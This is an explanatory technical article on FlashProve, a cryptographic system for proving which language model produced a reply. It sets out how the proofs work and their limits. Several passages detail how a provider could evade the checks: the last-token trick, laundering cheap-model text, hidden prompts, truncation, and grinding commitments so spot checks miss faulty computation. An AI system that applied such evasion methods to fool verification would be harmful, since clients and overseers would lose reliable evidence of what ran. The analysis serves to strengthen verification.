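# How Anthropic's FlashProve proves which model produced an output

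## What FlashProve is for and the ideas behind it

FlashProve is an open-source research prototype for checking which language model produced a piece of text. The provider, which runs the model, publishes a short value that ties the provider to one model. It then sends a reply with a cryptographic proof that this model produced the reply. The client, who receives the reply, can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the numbers inside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the work on 2 November 2026 and calls the technique provable inference.

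Without such a proof, someone who uses a hosted model has to trust that the text they receive came from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the post that announced FlashProve, gives two examples of what can go wrong unnoticed. A routing service, which passes requests on to models that others run, may substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may alter the reply's tokens before they reach the client. In both cases the text can still seem competent, so its quality is a poor guide to its origin.

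Providers have their own motives to cut corners. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for a successor system, lists ways to save money without changing the model name: serving a smaller model when demand is high, storing the model's numbers at lower precision than advertised, skipping some of its layers, or returning an old answer to a similar question. Song argues that none of these shows in the visible text when substitution is infrequent.

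Outside evaluators face a related difficulty. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. A research meeting on verification also spent a good deal of time on this problem. According to its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looked feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor's results may no longer hold for a modified version, and a developer has its own reasons to detect tampering by insiders.

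Clients usually can't check a reply by running the model again and comparing the outputs. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, point out that clients cannot feasibly run large models themselves, and if the model is closed, they don't have the weights. A digital signature takes little computation, but it shows only who sent a reply, and as Song observes, a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. Some processors can attest to the program they ran, but then the client has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. In *Sable*, a paper on a concurrent proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) argues for cryptographic proofs because anyone can check one at any later time, without the weights and without trusting the hardware. However, the provider has to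 do far more computation to produce one.

### The release

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with outside cryptographers. The announcement lists Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain of Anthropic; Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne; Miranda Christ and Ben Mayer of MIT; and Rahul Dalal of the company Succinct. Chiesa is also affiliated with StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proofs for blockchains, and Mayer and Dalal took part through Anthropic's fellowship programmes. Anthropic had earlier made a public commitment to develop a prototype of provable inference, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary.

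Pogorelec describes three programs in the GitHub repository: a prover, which makes proofs, and two verifiers, which check them. The fast verifier is written in C++ and meant for daily use. The slow one is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It serves as a reference for testing the C++ verifier, and the two agreed on every test proof. The repository also contains a specification of the protocol, formal proofs of its security properties, and an interactive visualizer that helps readers go through the Lean statements. Everything is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code.

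Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team turned to formal proofs in Lean because Claude helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The Lean proofs cover the protocol, the rules by which the two sides make and check a proof. They do not cover the prover program or the C++ verifier, which the team tested in the ordinary way.

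Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a large model whose weights Meta makes available for download. The repository does not include the weights, so anyone repeating the test has to download them separately under Meta's licence. No Claude service comes with FlashProve proofs. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other lab. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", which seems fair given that the proofs take 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally.

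### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole common word or part of a rare one. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that define the model and are set during training. Inference means running the trained model. At each step, the computer combines the tokens so far with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick a token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

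There are two common ways to pick the next token. Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The sky is": "blue" with a score of 10, "clear" with 9 and "grey" with 8. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, here "blue". Random sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them. Under the usual rule, a token's probability is proportional to *e* to the power of its score, which gives about 67% for "blue", 24% for "clear" and 9% for "grey".

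With greedy decoding, the weights and the preceding text determine exactly one correct next token (ties aside), so a checker can compare the reply with it. With random sampling, "grey" is a legitimate outcome too, and the checker would also need assurance that the provider drew it fairly and did not keep drawing until a convenient word came up. FlashProve does not check sampling. According to Solberg, a proof by default covers up to 1,024 tokens of text and checks one token, the one greedy decoding would choose next.

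Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In such a model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component selects which of them process each token. According to Solberg, Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them, about 4%, for each token. The work of proving grows with these active parameters, not with the total.

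zkLLM, an earlier proof system from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. Maverick is about thirty times larger than zkLLM's biggest model by total parameters, but only about a quarter larger by active parameters, which are a closer measure of the work done for each token. The headline figure of 400 billion is therefore a better measure of how much data FlashProve can commit to and manage than of how much arithmetic it proves per token.

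Quantization is the practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory and time. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantizing from 16 to 4 bits means moving each weight to the nearest of a few allowed levels. For a model of Maverick's size, this shrinks the weights from about 800 gigabytes to about 200. The result is a slightly different model that computes slightly different scores, so sometimes a different token gets the highest score. Quantization is common and legitimate, though a provider can abuse it by advertising one precision and serving another. Readers of a claim that a model produced a reply therefore need to know which set of weights the claim refers to. Anthropic's own test used a third party's 4-bit release of Maverick, so its proofs concern those 4-bit weights and not the ones Meta trained.

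### Commitments and proofs

The provider answers that question with a commitment, a short published value that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The commitment relies mainly on a hash function, which anyone can compute and which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. With a good hash function, changing a single bit of the input scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

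In the simplest kind of commitment, the provider picks a long random number *r*, computes *C* = *H*(*r*, *W*) from *r* and the weights *W*, and publishes *C*. To swap in other weights later, the provider would have to find a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible. The weights also stay hidden, because an outsider who doesn't know *r* cannot test guesses at them. FlashProve's commitment is more elaborate, but it also binds the provider to the weights and keeps them hidden. If an evaluator and a customer verify their proofs against the same commitment, they have dealt with the same weights.

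In textbook uses, the party that made the commitment later opens it by revealing *r* and *W*, and everyone recomputes the hash. A company that keeps its weights secret can't do that, so FlashProve uses a zkSNARK ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge") to show that the weights behind *C* produced a reply without opening *C*. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone did a computation correctly, which others can check without exchanging messages with the prover or learning the secret inputs.

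The provider runs the prover and the client runs the verifier. Both programs have the public statement *x*, which consists of the commitment, the text and the token to check. Only the prover has the secret *w*, which in this case consists of the weights and the randomness in the commitment. The two sides agree in advance on a relation *R*(*x*, *w*), which holds when *w* matches the commitment and the model with those weights gives that token. A zkSNARK for *R* has to meet three requirements.

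Completeness means that if *R*(*x*, *w*) holds and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts the proof. An honest provider can therefore prove which model produced its reply.

Soundness means that any cheating prover with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. For example, Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for the interactive form of Sable's proof.

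Because the commitment *C* is a hash, the proof must be an argument of knowledge. A hash is much shorter than its input, so other inputs with the same hash exist, even though nobody can find them. The statement that some weights match *C* and give this token could therefore be true of almost any token. An argument of knowledge also requires a prover whose proofs pass to hold such weights, and the only ones it can feasibly hold are those it committed to.

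Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a program that must produce something that looks just like a real proof without having *w*. If it can, then real proofs cannot contain usable information about *w*. A company with secret weights needs this property. Sable's proofs lack it, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable in its present form suits only models whose weights are already public.

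FlashProve uses hash functions to build the proofs as well as the commitment. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), Anthropic says this design offers security against quantum computers, and Starknet, a blockchain network, relies on proofs of the same family.

### From a model to a checked reply

All of this requires a computation that gives the same result every time. Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so a sum can change slightly when the hardware adds its terms in a different order. The difference is usually harmless, but occasionally it changes which token has the highest score, and a changed token affects every token after it. FlashProve therefore proves its statement about an integer model, a version of the model that uses exact integer arithmetic.

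Song objects that a provider's servers don't run the integer model. When the integer model and the served model produce different outputs, even an honest provider cannot produce a proof for the reply it sent. This is a serious objection for a provider that wants to leave its serving system as it is. A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model, but any accuracy lost in rewriting the model would then affect its customers.

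In order, the steps are these:

1. **Make the model exact.** The provider rewrites the model in integer arithmetic.
2. **Commit.** It computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it, before any proof.
3. **Answer.** It runs the model on a client's request and sends the reply.
4. **Prove.** It runs the prover on the text afterwards, usually for a group of requests at once.
5. **Check.** The client runs the verifier on the commitment, the text and the proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects.

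## What exactly a proof establishes

A client whose verifier accepts a FlashProve proof learns that one exactly worded statement is true, and by default that statement is about a single token. Popular accounts describe something much broader. The headline of Constantin's article refers to proving which model "really answered you", and Pogorelec describes a proof that one specific model generated one specific reply.

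### The statement as a relation

The public statement *x* consists of the commitment *C*, the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ of the window (the text that one proof covers) and the token *y* that, according to the provider, comes next. The secret input *w* consists of the weights *W* and the commitment's random number *r*. Both programs also know *F*, the fixed procedure of the integer model, which takes weights and a window and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The relation *R*(*x*, *w*) holds when two conditions are true together:

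1. *C* is the commitment to *W* made with *r*.
2. Among the scores *F*(*W*; *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), the score of *y* is the highest.

Neither condition is worth much alone. The first only shows that the provider knows the weights behind its own commitment. The second is trivial for anyone who may choose *W* freely, because it is easy to construct weights that put any desired token on top. The proof is informative because the same *W* has to satisfy both conditions, and the provider fixed *W* when it published *C*. (If two tokens tie for the highest score, *F* also needs a fixed rule for choosing between them.)

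The second condition takes the window as given and constrains only *y*. The statement can therefore be true whether the tokens in the window came from the client, the committed model, another model or an attacker.

Solberg starts from the guarantee a client would ideally want, which is that the whole output follows from the committed weights, the prompt and a random seed that the provider did not choose. Sable proves a statement of this kind, covering every generated token and the stopping rule. FlashProve's default relation has no seed or stopping rule, and its output is one token long.

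In practice, a client relies on whatever relation the verifier program enforces. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. To check, someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

### One token or every token

The relation above is the default check. An optional policy, the whole-reply check, covers every token of a stored reply. Suppose the prompt takes up the first *m* tokens of the window and the reply the rest. The second condition then becomes a separate condition for each reply token *t*ᵢ, which must meet some criterion given the scores *F*(*W*; *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁). In a model like Maverick, the computation at each position uses only that token and the ones before it, so a single pass over the window yields the scores for all of these conditions.

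Requiring greedy choice at every position, so that each token must be the integer model's top token, would reject most honest replies if the provider's servers run the usual floating-point model. According to Solberg, the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, about 14 tokens in a 200-token reply would fail. If failures were independent, fewer than one honest reply in a million would pass. A model's own greedy text is probably more predictable than Wikipedia, so the real rate may be lower, but even at 1%, only about 13% of honest 200-token replies would pass under the same assumption.

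Failures happen when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026), a paper on a different problem in language model inference, gives a sufficient condition for the top token to stay the same. If the top token leads by more than 2ε and no score moves by more than ε, it stays on top, because its score falls by at most ε and every other score rises by at most ε. In the earlier example, "blue" scores 10 and "clear" scores 9. Errors of up to 0.4 leave "blue" on top, but errors of 0.6 could give 9.4 for "blue" and 9.6 for "clear".

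Solberg describes FlashProve's criterion for the whole-reply check as looser than greedy choice but gives no formula. The formula matters because a cheat can exploit any slack it allows for rounding errors in honest runs. Two possible kinds of rule illustrate this, though FlashProve may not use either.

One approach is to allow a margin. If the served model's scores never differ from the integer model's by more than ε, then any token the served model ranks first must score within 2ε of the top in the integer model. A verifier that accepts every token within 2ε of the top would therefore never reject an honest greedy reply. But a provider could choose freely among the accepted tokens. For example, with ε = 0.6 and integer scores of 10 for "blue", 9 for "clear" and 8 for "grey", the rule rejects "grey" but accepts both "blue" and "clear".

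The other is a quota, which allows some share of the tokens to break the rule entirely. Under the default quota in Song's FlashProve-Next, a provider may substitute just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this default to catch coarse cheating, such as sending whole requests to a cheaper model. The system checks only a random sample of the work, and tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the resources needed for proving by a factor of about 6.6.

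Anyone who plans to rely on FlashProve's whole-reply check should therefore look up the exact rule in the protocol specification and the verifier's code, and work out how far a reply can drift and still pass.

### A 300-token prompt with a 200-token reply

Take a prompt of 300 tokens, *t*₁ to *t*₃₀₀, and a reply of 200 tokens, *t*₃₀₁ to *t*₅₀₀. Everything fits into one window.

Under the default check, a proof about the end of the reply has the first 499 tokens as its window and *t*₅₀₀ as its claimed output. It verifies only *t*₅₀₀ and takes the other 199 reply tokens as given, since they are part of the window. A proof with the prompt alone as its window would verify the first token of the reply. The whole-reply check covers all 200 reply tokens, up to the slack in its criterion. Neither check verifies the prompt, but the client knows what they sent and can compare it with the window.

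| What happened to the reply | Default check on the last token | Whole-reply check |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model wrote all 200 tokens | Catches it only if the committed model would have chosen a different last token | Catches it if the text breaks the criterion |
| A cheaper model wrote 199 tokens and the committed model wrote the last | Misses it | Catches it if the text breaks the criterion |
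| The provider reused an old answer to a similar question | Usually misses it | Catches it if the old text fits the new question too badly |
| Someone altered *t*₃₅₀ before the provider made the proof | Misses it unless the change affects the last token | Catches it if the altered text breaks the criterion |
| Someone altered *t*₃₅₀ after the provider made the proof | Catches it | Catches it |
| The provider cut the reply off after 120 tokens | Misses it | Misses it |

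The default check does poorly in the first row because the end of a reply is easy to predict. The last token is often a full stop, and two quite different models will both predict it. A provider that knows which token the proof will cover can also do what the second row describes. It can have the cheap model write the first 499 tokens, run the committed model once over them, and use its prediction for the last token, so that the proof passes every time.

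This trick wouldn't save much money for a provider that proves every reply. Proving costs so much more than normal inference that the provider's total cost would fall by less than 2% even if generating the text were free. The trick is more useful to someone who wants to change what the reply says, or to a provider whose clients only occasionally ask for proofs.

The two rows about *t*₃₅₀ describe two attacks that are easy to confuse. If someone alters the text between the provider and the client, the client's window no longer matches the one in the proof. In proofs of this family, the verifier normally derives its random challenges from the public statement, so a proof made for one text fails on another, and an attacker without the weights can't make a new one. The default check therefore protects all 500 tokens well against this attack. An attacker inside the provider's servers has a better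 chance, because the prover receives the altered text and proves a true statement about it.

The default check would be more useful if the client chose the position at random after the provider had fixed the reply. If the committed model would have chosen differently at 30% of the positions, one random check catches the substitution 30% of the time, and ten independent checks catch it 97% of the time. But at the 6.8% mismatch rate, about half of replies from an honest provider would also fail at least one of ten checks, so a client could treat one failure as evidence of cheating only if the provider serves the integer model itself.

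With 200 default checks, one for each position, the client would have the strict version of the whole-reply check. The prompt and the weights determine the first greedy token, the prompt and that token determine the second, and so on. If all 200 checks pass, the reply is exactly what the integer model would have produced, so it doesn't matter whether a cheaper model generated it first. Song makes a similar point about a cheat that the paper calls laundering, in which a provider generates text with a cheap model and then runs the real one over it. If every final token complies with the sampling rule, Song counts this as a legitimate way to speed up inference. The argument fails under a looser criterion, because the cheap model's text can then differ from the real model's and still pass.

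### What an accepted proof leaves open

A valid proof does not establish that the answer is true, because the relation only compares scores. If the committed model wrongly gives "Sydney" the highest score when asked for the capital of Australia, a valid proof shows only that it gave "Sydney" the highest score. Nor does a proof verify information from outside tools, a limit that Song also states for FlashProve-Next. If a model looks up a share price and the tool returns a false figure, that figure enters the window as given text, and the proof is still valid when the model repeats it.

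The proof does not show that the provider sampled honestly, because the relation does not include a random draw. In the "sky" example, an honest sampler picks "grey" about 9% of the time. A provider that wants "grey" can keep drawing, with an 85% chance of getting it at least once in 20 draws. A criterion loose enough to accept "grey" would accept it on the first draw or the twentieth. To rule this out, the proof has to include the source of randomness, and the provider must not control that source. Sable derives its seed from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve-Next commits to a sampling key, but Song explicitly leaves out protection against a provider that keeps trying new values of its own random number.

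According to Solberg, a reply that someone cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. Whether *t*₄₂₀ is the right successor depends only on *t*₁ to *t*₄₁₉, so the first 120 tokens of a good 200-token reply are as provable as all 200. Cutting a reply can badly change its meaning, for instance if it removes a list of patients who should avoid a recommended drug. A model finishes a reply by choosing a special end token, so a client could in principle ask for a proof that this token is the greedy successor of the whole reply it received. A shortened reply would fail because the committed model would have continued. But the default check covers only one token, so such a proof would verify the ending and none of the words. It also doesn't help with replies that stop at a length limit.

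An accepted proof does not rule out hidden instructions. Many providers put a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model, before the user's text without showing it to the user. Suppose this prompt tells the model to recommend a certain brand of camera, and the provider leaves it out of the window. The whole-reply check may fail at the token where the brand first appears, because the committed model would have named another brand without the instruction. The default check on the last token will probably pass, since the brand is already in the window by then and the model only has to finish the sentence. If a proof is rejected, a hidden prompt is not necessarily the reason, since rounding could also cause the rejection.

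To prove what a model did with a legitimate confidential prompt, a provider has to put the prompt into the public window. The same applies to hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Song's design solves both problems by having the provider commit to the hidden prompts and keep them, along with the hidden reasoning, among the secret inputs.

A proof does not establish when or where the model ran, because the relation contains no date and no machine. Anyone who holds *W* and *r* can make the proof on suitable hardware months after the client received the reply. Song says that FlashProve-Next's statement is about possessing a valid record of the computation, not about which GPU did the work. Song adds that recomputing such a record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so a provider gains nothing by it. However, one of the uses that Razzaq reports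 from Anthropic's list is for regulators to confirm that certain hardware is serving inference, and they would need separate evidence of which machines did the work.

A proof does not establish the model's name. The public statement contains the commitment *C* but not the words "Llama 4 Maverick". A provider could commit to a small model, publish the commitment under a large model's name and still produce valid proofs for every reply, so somebody has to vouch for the link between the name and the commitment.

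### What "identity" means here

FlashProve's default check can pass a 200-token response when the committed model chose only the last token. Anthropic writes that cryptographic proofs let a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. This accurately describes the goal but overstates what the default check proves.

In a personal blog post, Kind divides verifiable inference into four guarantees: the provider passes on the client's input unchanged, uses the settings the client asked for, runs the requested model, and returns the output that model generated. FlashProve helps with the input guarantee insofar as the client can recognise their own prompt in the window. It does not check settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are drawn. It guarantees that the model matches the commitment, but not that it matches the product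 name. The output guarantee covers one token or, with some slack, the whole reply.

Identity in this setting is sameness over time: as long as the commitment stays the same, so do the weights, whatever anyone calls them.

A proof does not show that only one model could have produced a token. Many models would continue "The sky is" with "blue", and each of their providers could prove that output against its own commitment. It is more accurate to say that the default check proves the provider knows weights that match this commitment, and that the integer model with those weights ranks this token first after this text.

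## Making the model exact enough to prove

The relation in the last section requires a procedure *F* that always gives the same scores for the same weights and text. The software that providers normally run can give different scores for the same inputs.

### Why floating-point results vary

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer may have to round after every addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers have eight significant binary digits. Whole numbers up to 256 fit exactly, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones do. If a computer adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the total is 256, because the result rounds back to 256 after each addition. If it adds the two ones first, the total is 258.

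To compute each value in a language model, a GPU adds up thousands of products, splitting the work among many parallel units. Solberg notes that the result changes with the program that does the operation, the shape of the batch and the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on which other requests the server is handling, and the difference occasionally changes a token and therefore the rest of the reply.

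Serving software can make the results repeatable by fixing the order of the additions, but a proof would still have to show that the hardware rounded correctly after each of thousands of additions. With integers, the program can add the products exactly, in any order, and round once at the end.

Integers also suit the mathematics of the proof, which works with whole numbers modulo a large prime. In FlashProve this prime is just below 2⁶⁴. The designer must ensure that no value in the model grows past the prime and wraps around, as 60 + 50 gives 9 modulo 101. Otherwise an equation could hold modulo the prime but be false for ordinary integers, and a cheating provider could exploit the difference. Solberg calculates that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers reaches about 2²⁹, which leaves little room below the 31-bit prime that Sable uses but plenty below FlashProve's 64-bit prime.

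### FlashProve's integer model

FlashProve starts from a third party's 4-bit release of Maverick's weights. Such releases typically store each weight as a small integer, for example between −8 and 7, with one scale shared by a group of weights. Most of the model's work is multiplying weights by activations (the intermediate values it computes from the text) and adding up the products. If the activations are integers too, these sums are exact.

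The sums grow, so the integer model must divide and round them according to a fixed rule to keep their size manageable.

Some steps need more than sums of products. Softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one, needs the exponential function. Other steps need square roots or a curved activation function. FlashProve replaces these non-linear steps with lookup tables, which list the function's result, rounded to an integer, for every input that can occur. The tables are computed in advance and never change. The proof then only has to show that each output is the table's entry for its input.

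The tables are part of the definition of the model, so the client's verifier has to use the right ones. In Solberg's threat model for Sable, the server must never supply the tables, because it could then choose what the function computes. Two machines may also round a borderline entry differently, so Sable's setup program computes the entries in ordinary double precision, then recomputes with 60 digits any that lie very close to a rounding boundary.

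### A worked case

Solberg does not give FlashProve's table sizes or rounding rules, so this example uses small numbers and rules like Sable's.

Take three activations, 0.82, −0.31 and 0.55. In units of 1/64 they round to the integers 52, −20 and 35. The three weights are 6, −3 and 5 in units of 1/8. The sum of the products is

52 × 6 + (−20) × (−3) + 35 × 5 = 312 + 60 + 175 = 547,

in units of 1/512. To return to units of 1/64, the program divides by 8 and rounds to the nearest integer: 547 / 8 = 68.375, which gives 68. This stands for 1.0625, while the unrounded activations would have given 1.075.

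To prove the rounding step, the prover shows that 547 = 8 × 68 + 3 and that the remainder, 3, is at least −4 and less than 4. No other quotient leaves a remainder in that range, so the prover has no choice about the result.

Softmax appears in attention, the part of the model that decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. Suppose three earlier tokens have attention scores of 12, 8 and 5, in units of 1/4. The program subtracts each score from the highest, which gives differences *d* of 0, 4 and 7, and looks them up in a table with the entries

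*T*[*d*] = 1024 × *e*^(−*d*/4), rounded to the nearest integer.

The entries are 1,024, 377 and 178, which add up to 1,579. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 64.9%, 23.9% and 11.3%. These shares agree with the exact softmax to within 0.02 percentage points.

The program must also store the shares as integers. In units of 1/1024 they round to 664, 244 and 115, which add up to 1,023 instead of 1,024. A fourth token with a score of −20 would have a difference of 32 and a table entry of 0, because 1024 × *e*⁻⁸ is about 0.34. The exact model would give this token a tiny influence, but the integer model gives it none. Errors like these are small and the same every time, but a large model makes many of them.

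### The loss of accuracy

The mismatch rates of 6.8% and 9.4% between the integer model and the 16-bit model come from tests on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They presumably reflect both the 4-bit weights and the integer arithmetic, so a provider that already serves the 4-bit release might see fewer mismatches.

Most mismatches probably occur where two tokens were almost equally likely, so a different token isn't necessarily a worse one. Finding out whether the integer model is worse at mathematics, programming or answering questions would require benchmarks for those tasks, and Solberg notes that FlashProve reports none. Sable's results on another model can't replace testing Maverick, but they are mildly encouraging. That model's integer version differs from the original at 13.7% of positions but scores within 1.4 points of it on two benchmarks.

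If mismatches were independent, a 200-token reply at the lower rate would have about a one in 1.3 million chance of matching throughout (0.932²⁰⁰). A ten-token reply would have a 49% chance.

Mismatches are unlikely to be independent, because some texts are much more predictable than others. Suppose that half of all replies have a mismatch rate of 1% per token and the other half 12.6%, which also averages 6.8%. Then about 13% of the predictable replies match on every token and almost none of the others do, so nearly 7% of all replies match. That is far better than one in a million, but a provider would still fail to prove about 93% of its honest replies by this standard.

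### What the provider has to serve

A provider that wants to prove strict greedy choice for every token therefore has to serve the integer model itself, with greedy decoding. Each token is then the integer model's top token by construction. The order of integer additions doesn't change the result, so the provider can still process requests in batches of any size, as long as its software rounds exactly where the definition prescribes.

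If the provider keeps serving the 16-bit model, it has to rely on the looser criterion of the whole-reply check. The default check covers only one token, but at a mismatch rate of 6.8% it would still fail for about one honest reply in 15.

### The objection in FlashProve-Next

Song considers it a fundamental flaw that systems like FlashProve prove a model other than the one that runs. The second part of the objection concerns secrecy.

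Zero knowledge requires that a simulator without the weights can imitate everything the client sees, including whether a proof arrives. If the provider fails to produce a proof because two hidden scores were nearly equal, the failure depends on activations that the simulator doesn't have, so the simulator cannot reproduce when failures occur. Song shows that even a failure rate of 2⁻²⁰ per reply, about one in a million, breaks strict zero knowledge. An adversary who sends 2²⁰ requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. At FlashProve's mismatch rate of 6.8%, the adversary would see one after about 15 requests on average.

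Floating-point results also depend on the batch, so a failed proof could reveal information about other customers' requests. The provider can't hide the failure by declaring an outage whenever a proof fails, because the announcement would reveal the same information.

This argument shows that the formal guarantee fails. It doesn't provide a way to recover the weights from failed proofs, and a single failure reveals very little. Song leaves open the harder question of how much an attacker could learn from millions of carefully chosen prompts.

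Neither part of the objection applies to a provider that serves the integer model with greedy decoding. The provider runs the same model that the proof covers, so there are no mismatches to cause failures.

But two other causes of failure could remain. One is overflow. Sable's integer function is undefined when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so an honest prover has to give up. With public weights this is harmless, since the client can run the model and confirm the overflow, but with secret weights the failure would leak information in the way Song describes. A designer can prevent the failure by clipping values that are too large. Solberg does not say how FlashProve handles such values.

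The other is random sampling. If the provider draws tokens at random and then tries to prove greedy choice, a failed proof reveals that the drawn token was not the top one. (Song lists fixed-seed decoding as an option in FlashProve, whereas Solberg says that FlashProve does not check sampling.)

So the objection is strong against a provider that attaches FlashProve proofs to the output of a floating-point model. If the provider serves the integer model instead, the main remaining drawbacks are the need for new serving software and any loss of accuracy.

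### Spot checks on the model as served

Song's alternative is to prove something about the floating-point computation itself. One could calculate how far rounding can move the final scores and accept any token within that margin, but worst-case errors multiply as they pass through the model. On Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Song found that a rigorous bound on a single layer's error was typically about 10⁸⁸ times the change the layer makes to its input, so a check with such a margin would accept any token.

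FlashProve-Next therefore checks small pieces of the computation separately:

1. The provider commits to the weights it really serves, its hidden prompts, its sampling rule and a rounding contract, which states how large an error each kind of operation may make.
2. The serving software runs in floating point, while added hooks record the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
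3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and only then does a random challenge select the pieces to check.
4. For each selected piece, the prover recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the permitted error.

Errors don't build up, because each check starts from the inputs that the serving software used. In the example with 256, 1 and 1, the exact sum is 258. Song's contract allows a relative error of 2⁻⁸ for storing a result in bfloat16, or about 1 in this case. Software that adds in higher precision and rounds once gets 258 and passes, but software that rounds to bfloat16 after each addition may get 256, which is outside the limit.

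The default threshold of one half for generated tokens also applies to the computation, so a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, weighted by the compute each part takes, and still pass. The 315 default samples include 105 from each of three pools: computation on the input, computation on the generated text, and choices of tokens. Separate pools are necessary because a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for only about 5% of the compute. With a single pool, a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold.

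Taking 105 samples per pool keeps the risk of missing a pool that is half bad below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰. Each sample misses the bad half with probability 1/2, so all 105 miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But the challenge comes from a hash of the provider's own commitment, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the commitment until all the samples miss the bad half. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the risk to 2⁻⁴¹. If the client supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, Song considers 51 samples per pool enough for a weaker target of 2⁻²⁰.

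### How well the spot checks work

In Song's tests of honest computations on five models, none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert computations exceeded its permitted error. An earlier test on two small models found failures caused by a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, which makes the GPU store some partial sums in bfloat16. In Qwen3-0.6B, three quarters of the prompt rows tested in two kinds of layer exceeded the permitted error, by factors of up to 31. Changing this setting and computing the final scores in higher precision slowed serving by 1.2% to 2.7%.

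Song also simulated several ways of cheating on Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows two measures of how much of the computation the checks marked as bad. The first counts only a block's own faults, and the second also counts faults in the blocks that feed it, up to three levels back.

| Cheat | Marked bad, each block alone | Marked bad, with three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a different, smaller model | 82.4% | 100% |
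| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 68.1% | 100% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 68.1% | 100% |
| Letting attention see only the last 16 tokens | 7.8% | 100% |
| Skipping every other layer and recording zeros | 0.01% | 98.7% |

The extra levels are necessary because of the cheat in the last row. Zero times any weight is zero, so a provider that skips a layer and records zeros passes nearly every local check. It isn't clear that the extra levels are sufficient. Song's results table gives 98.7% for this cheat, but the paper's text gives 38%, which would pass under the default 50% threshold. The one full proof with 315 samples also traced faults back only one level.

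That proof covered 152 tokens of text on Qwen3-0.6B and took 65 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. A later version with 153 samples took nine and a half minutes, about 103 times as long as inference. Relative to inference, the overhead of checking a small sample of a small model is thus no lower than that of FlashProve's complete proof for Maverick. The baselines differ, however. FlashProve-Next compares proving with serving one request at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently and so probably makes its relative overhead look lower. Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies, chosen at random.

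Recording the computation also reduces throughput. With an improved version of the hooks, the reduction was 1% to 13% on a model with 4 billion parameters, and only one of six settings met Song's target of 3% or less.

The promise that honest providers never fail depends on the GPU software always following the rounding contract, which Song acknowledges finite tests cannot establish. The tests found no failures in 1.85 million blocks, but at the 95% confidence level that is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 600,000 per block. At that rate, a proof with 210 samples of computation could fail for roughly one honest reply in 3,000, several hundred times Song's own limit of 2⁻²⁰. Song also doesn't claim strict zero knowledge if the contract fails on live requests. FlashProve-Next therefore replaces the known mismatches of the integer model with a risk that is much smaller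 but hard to measure.

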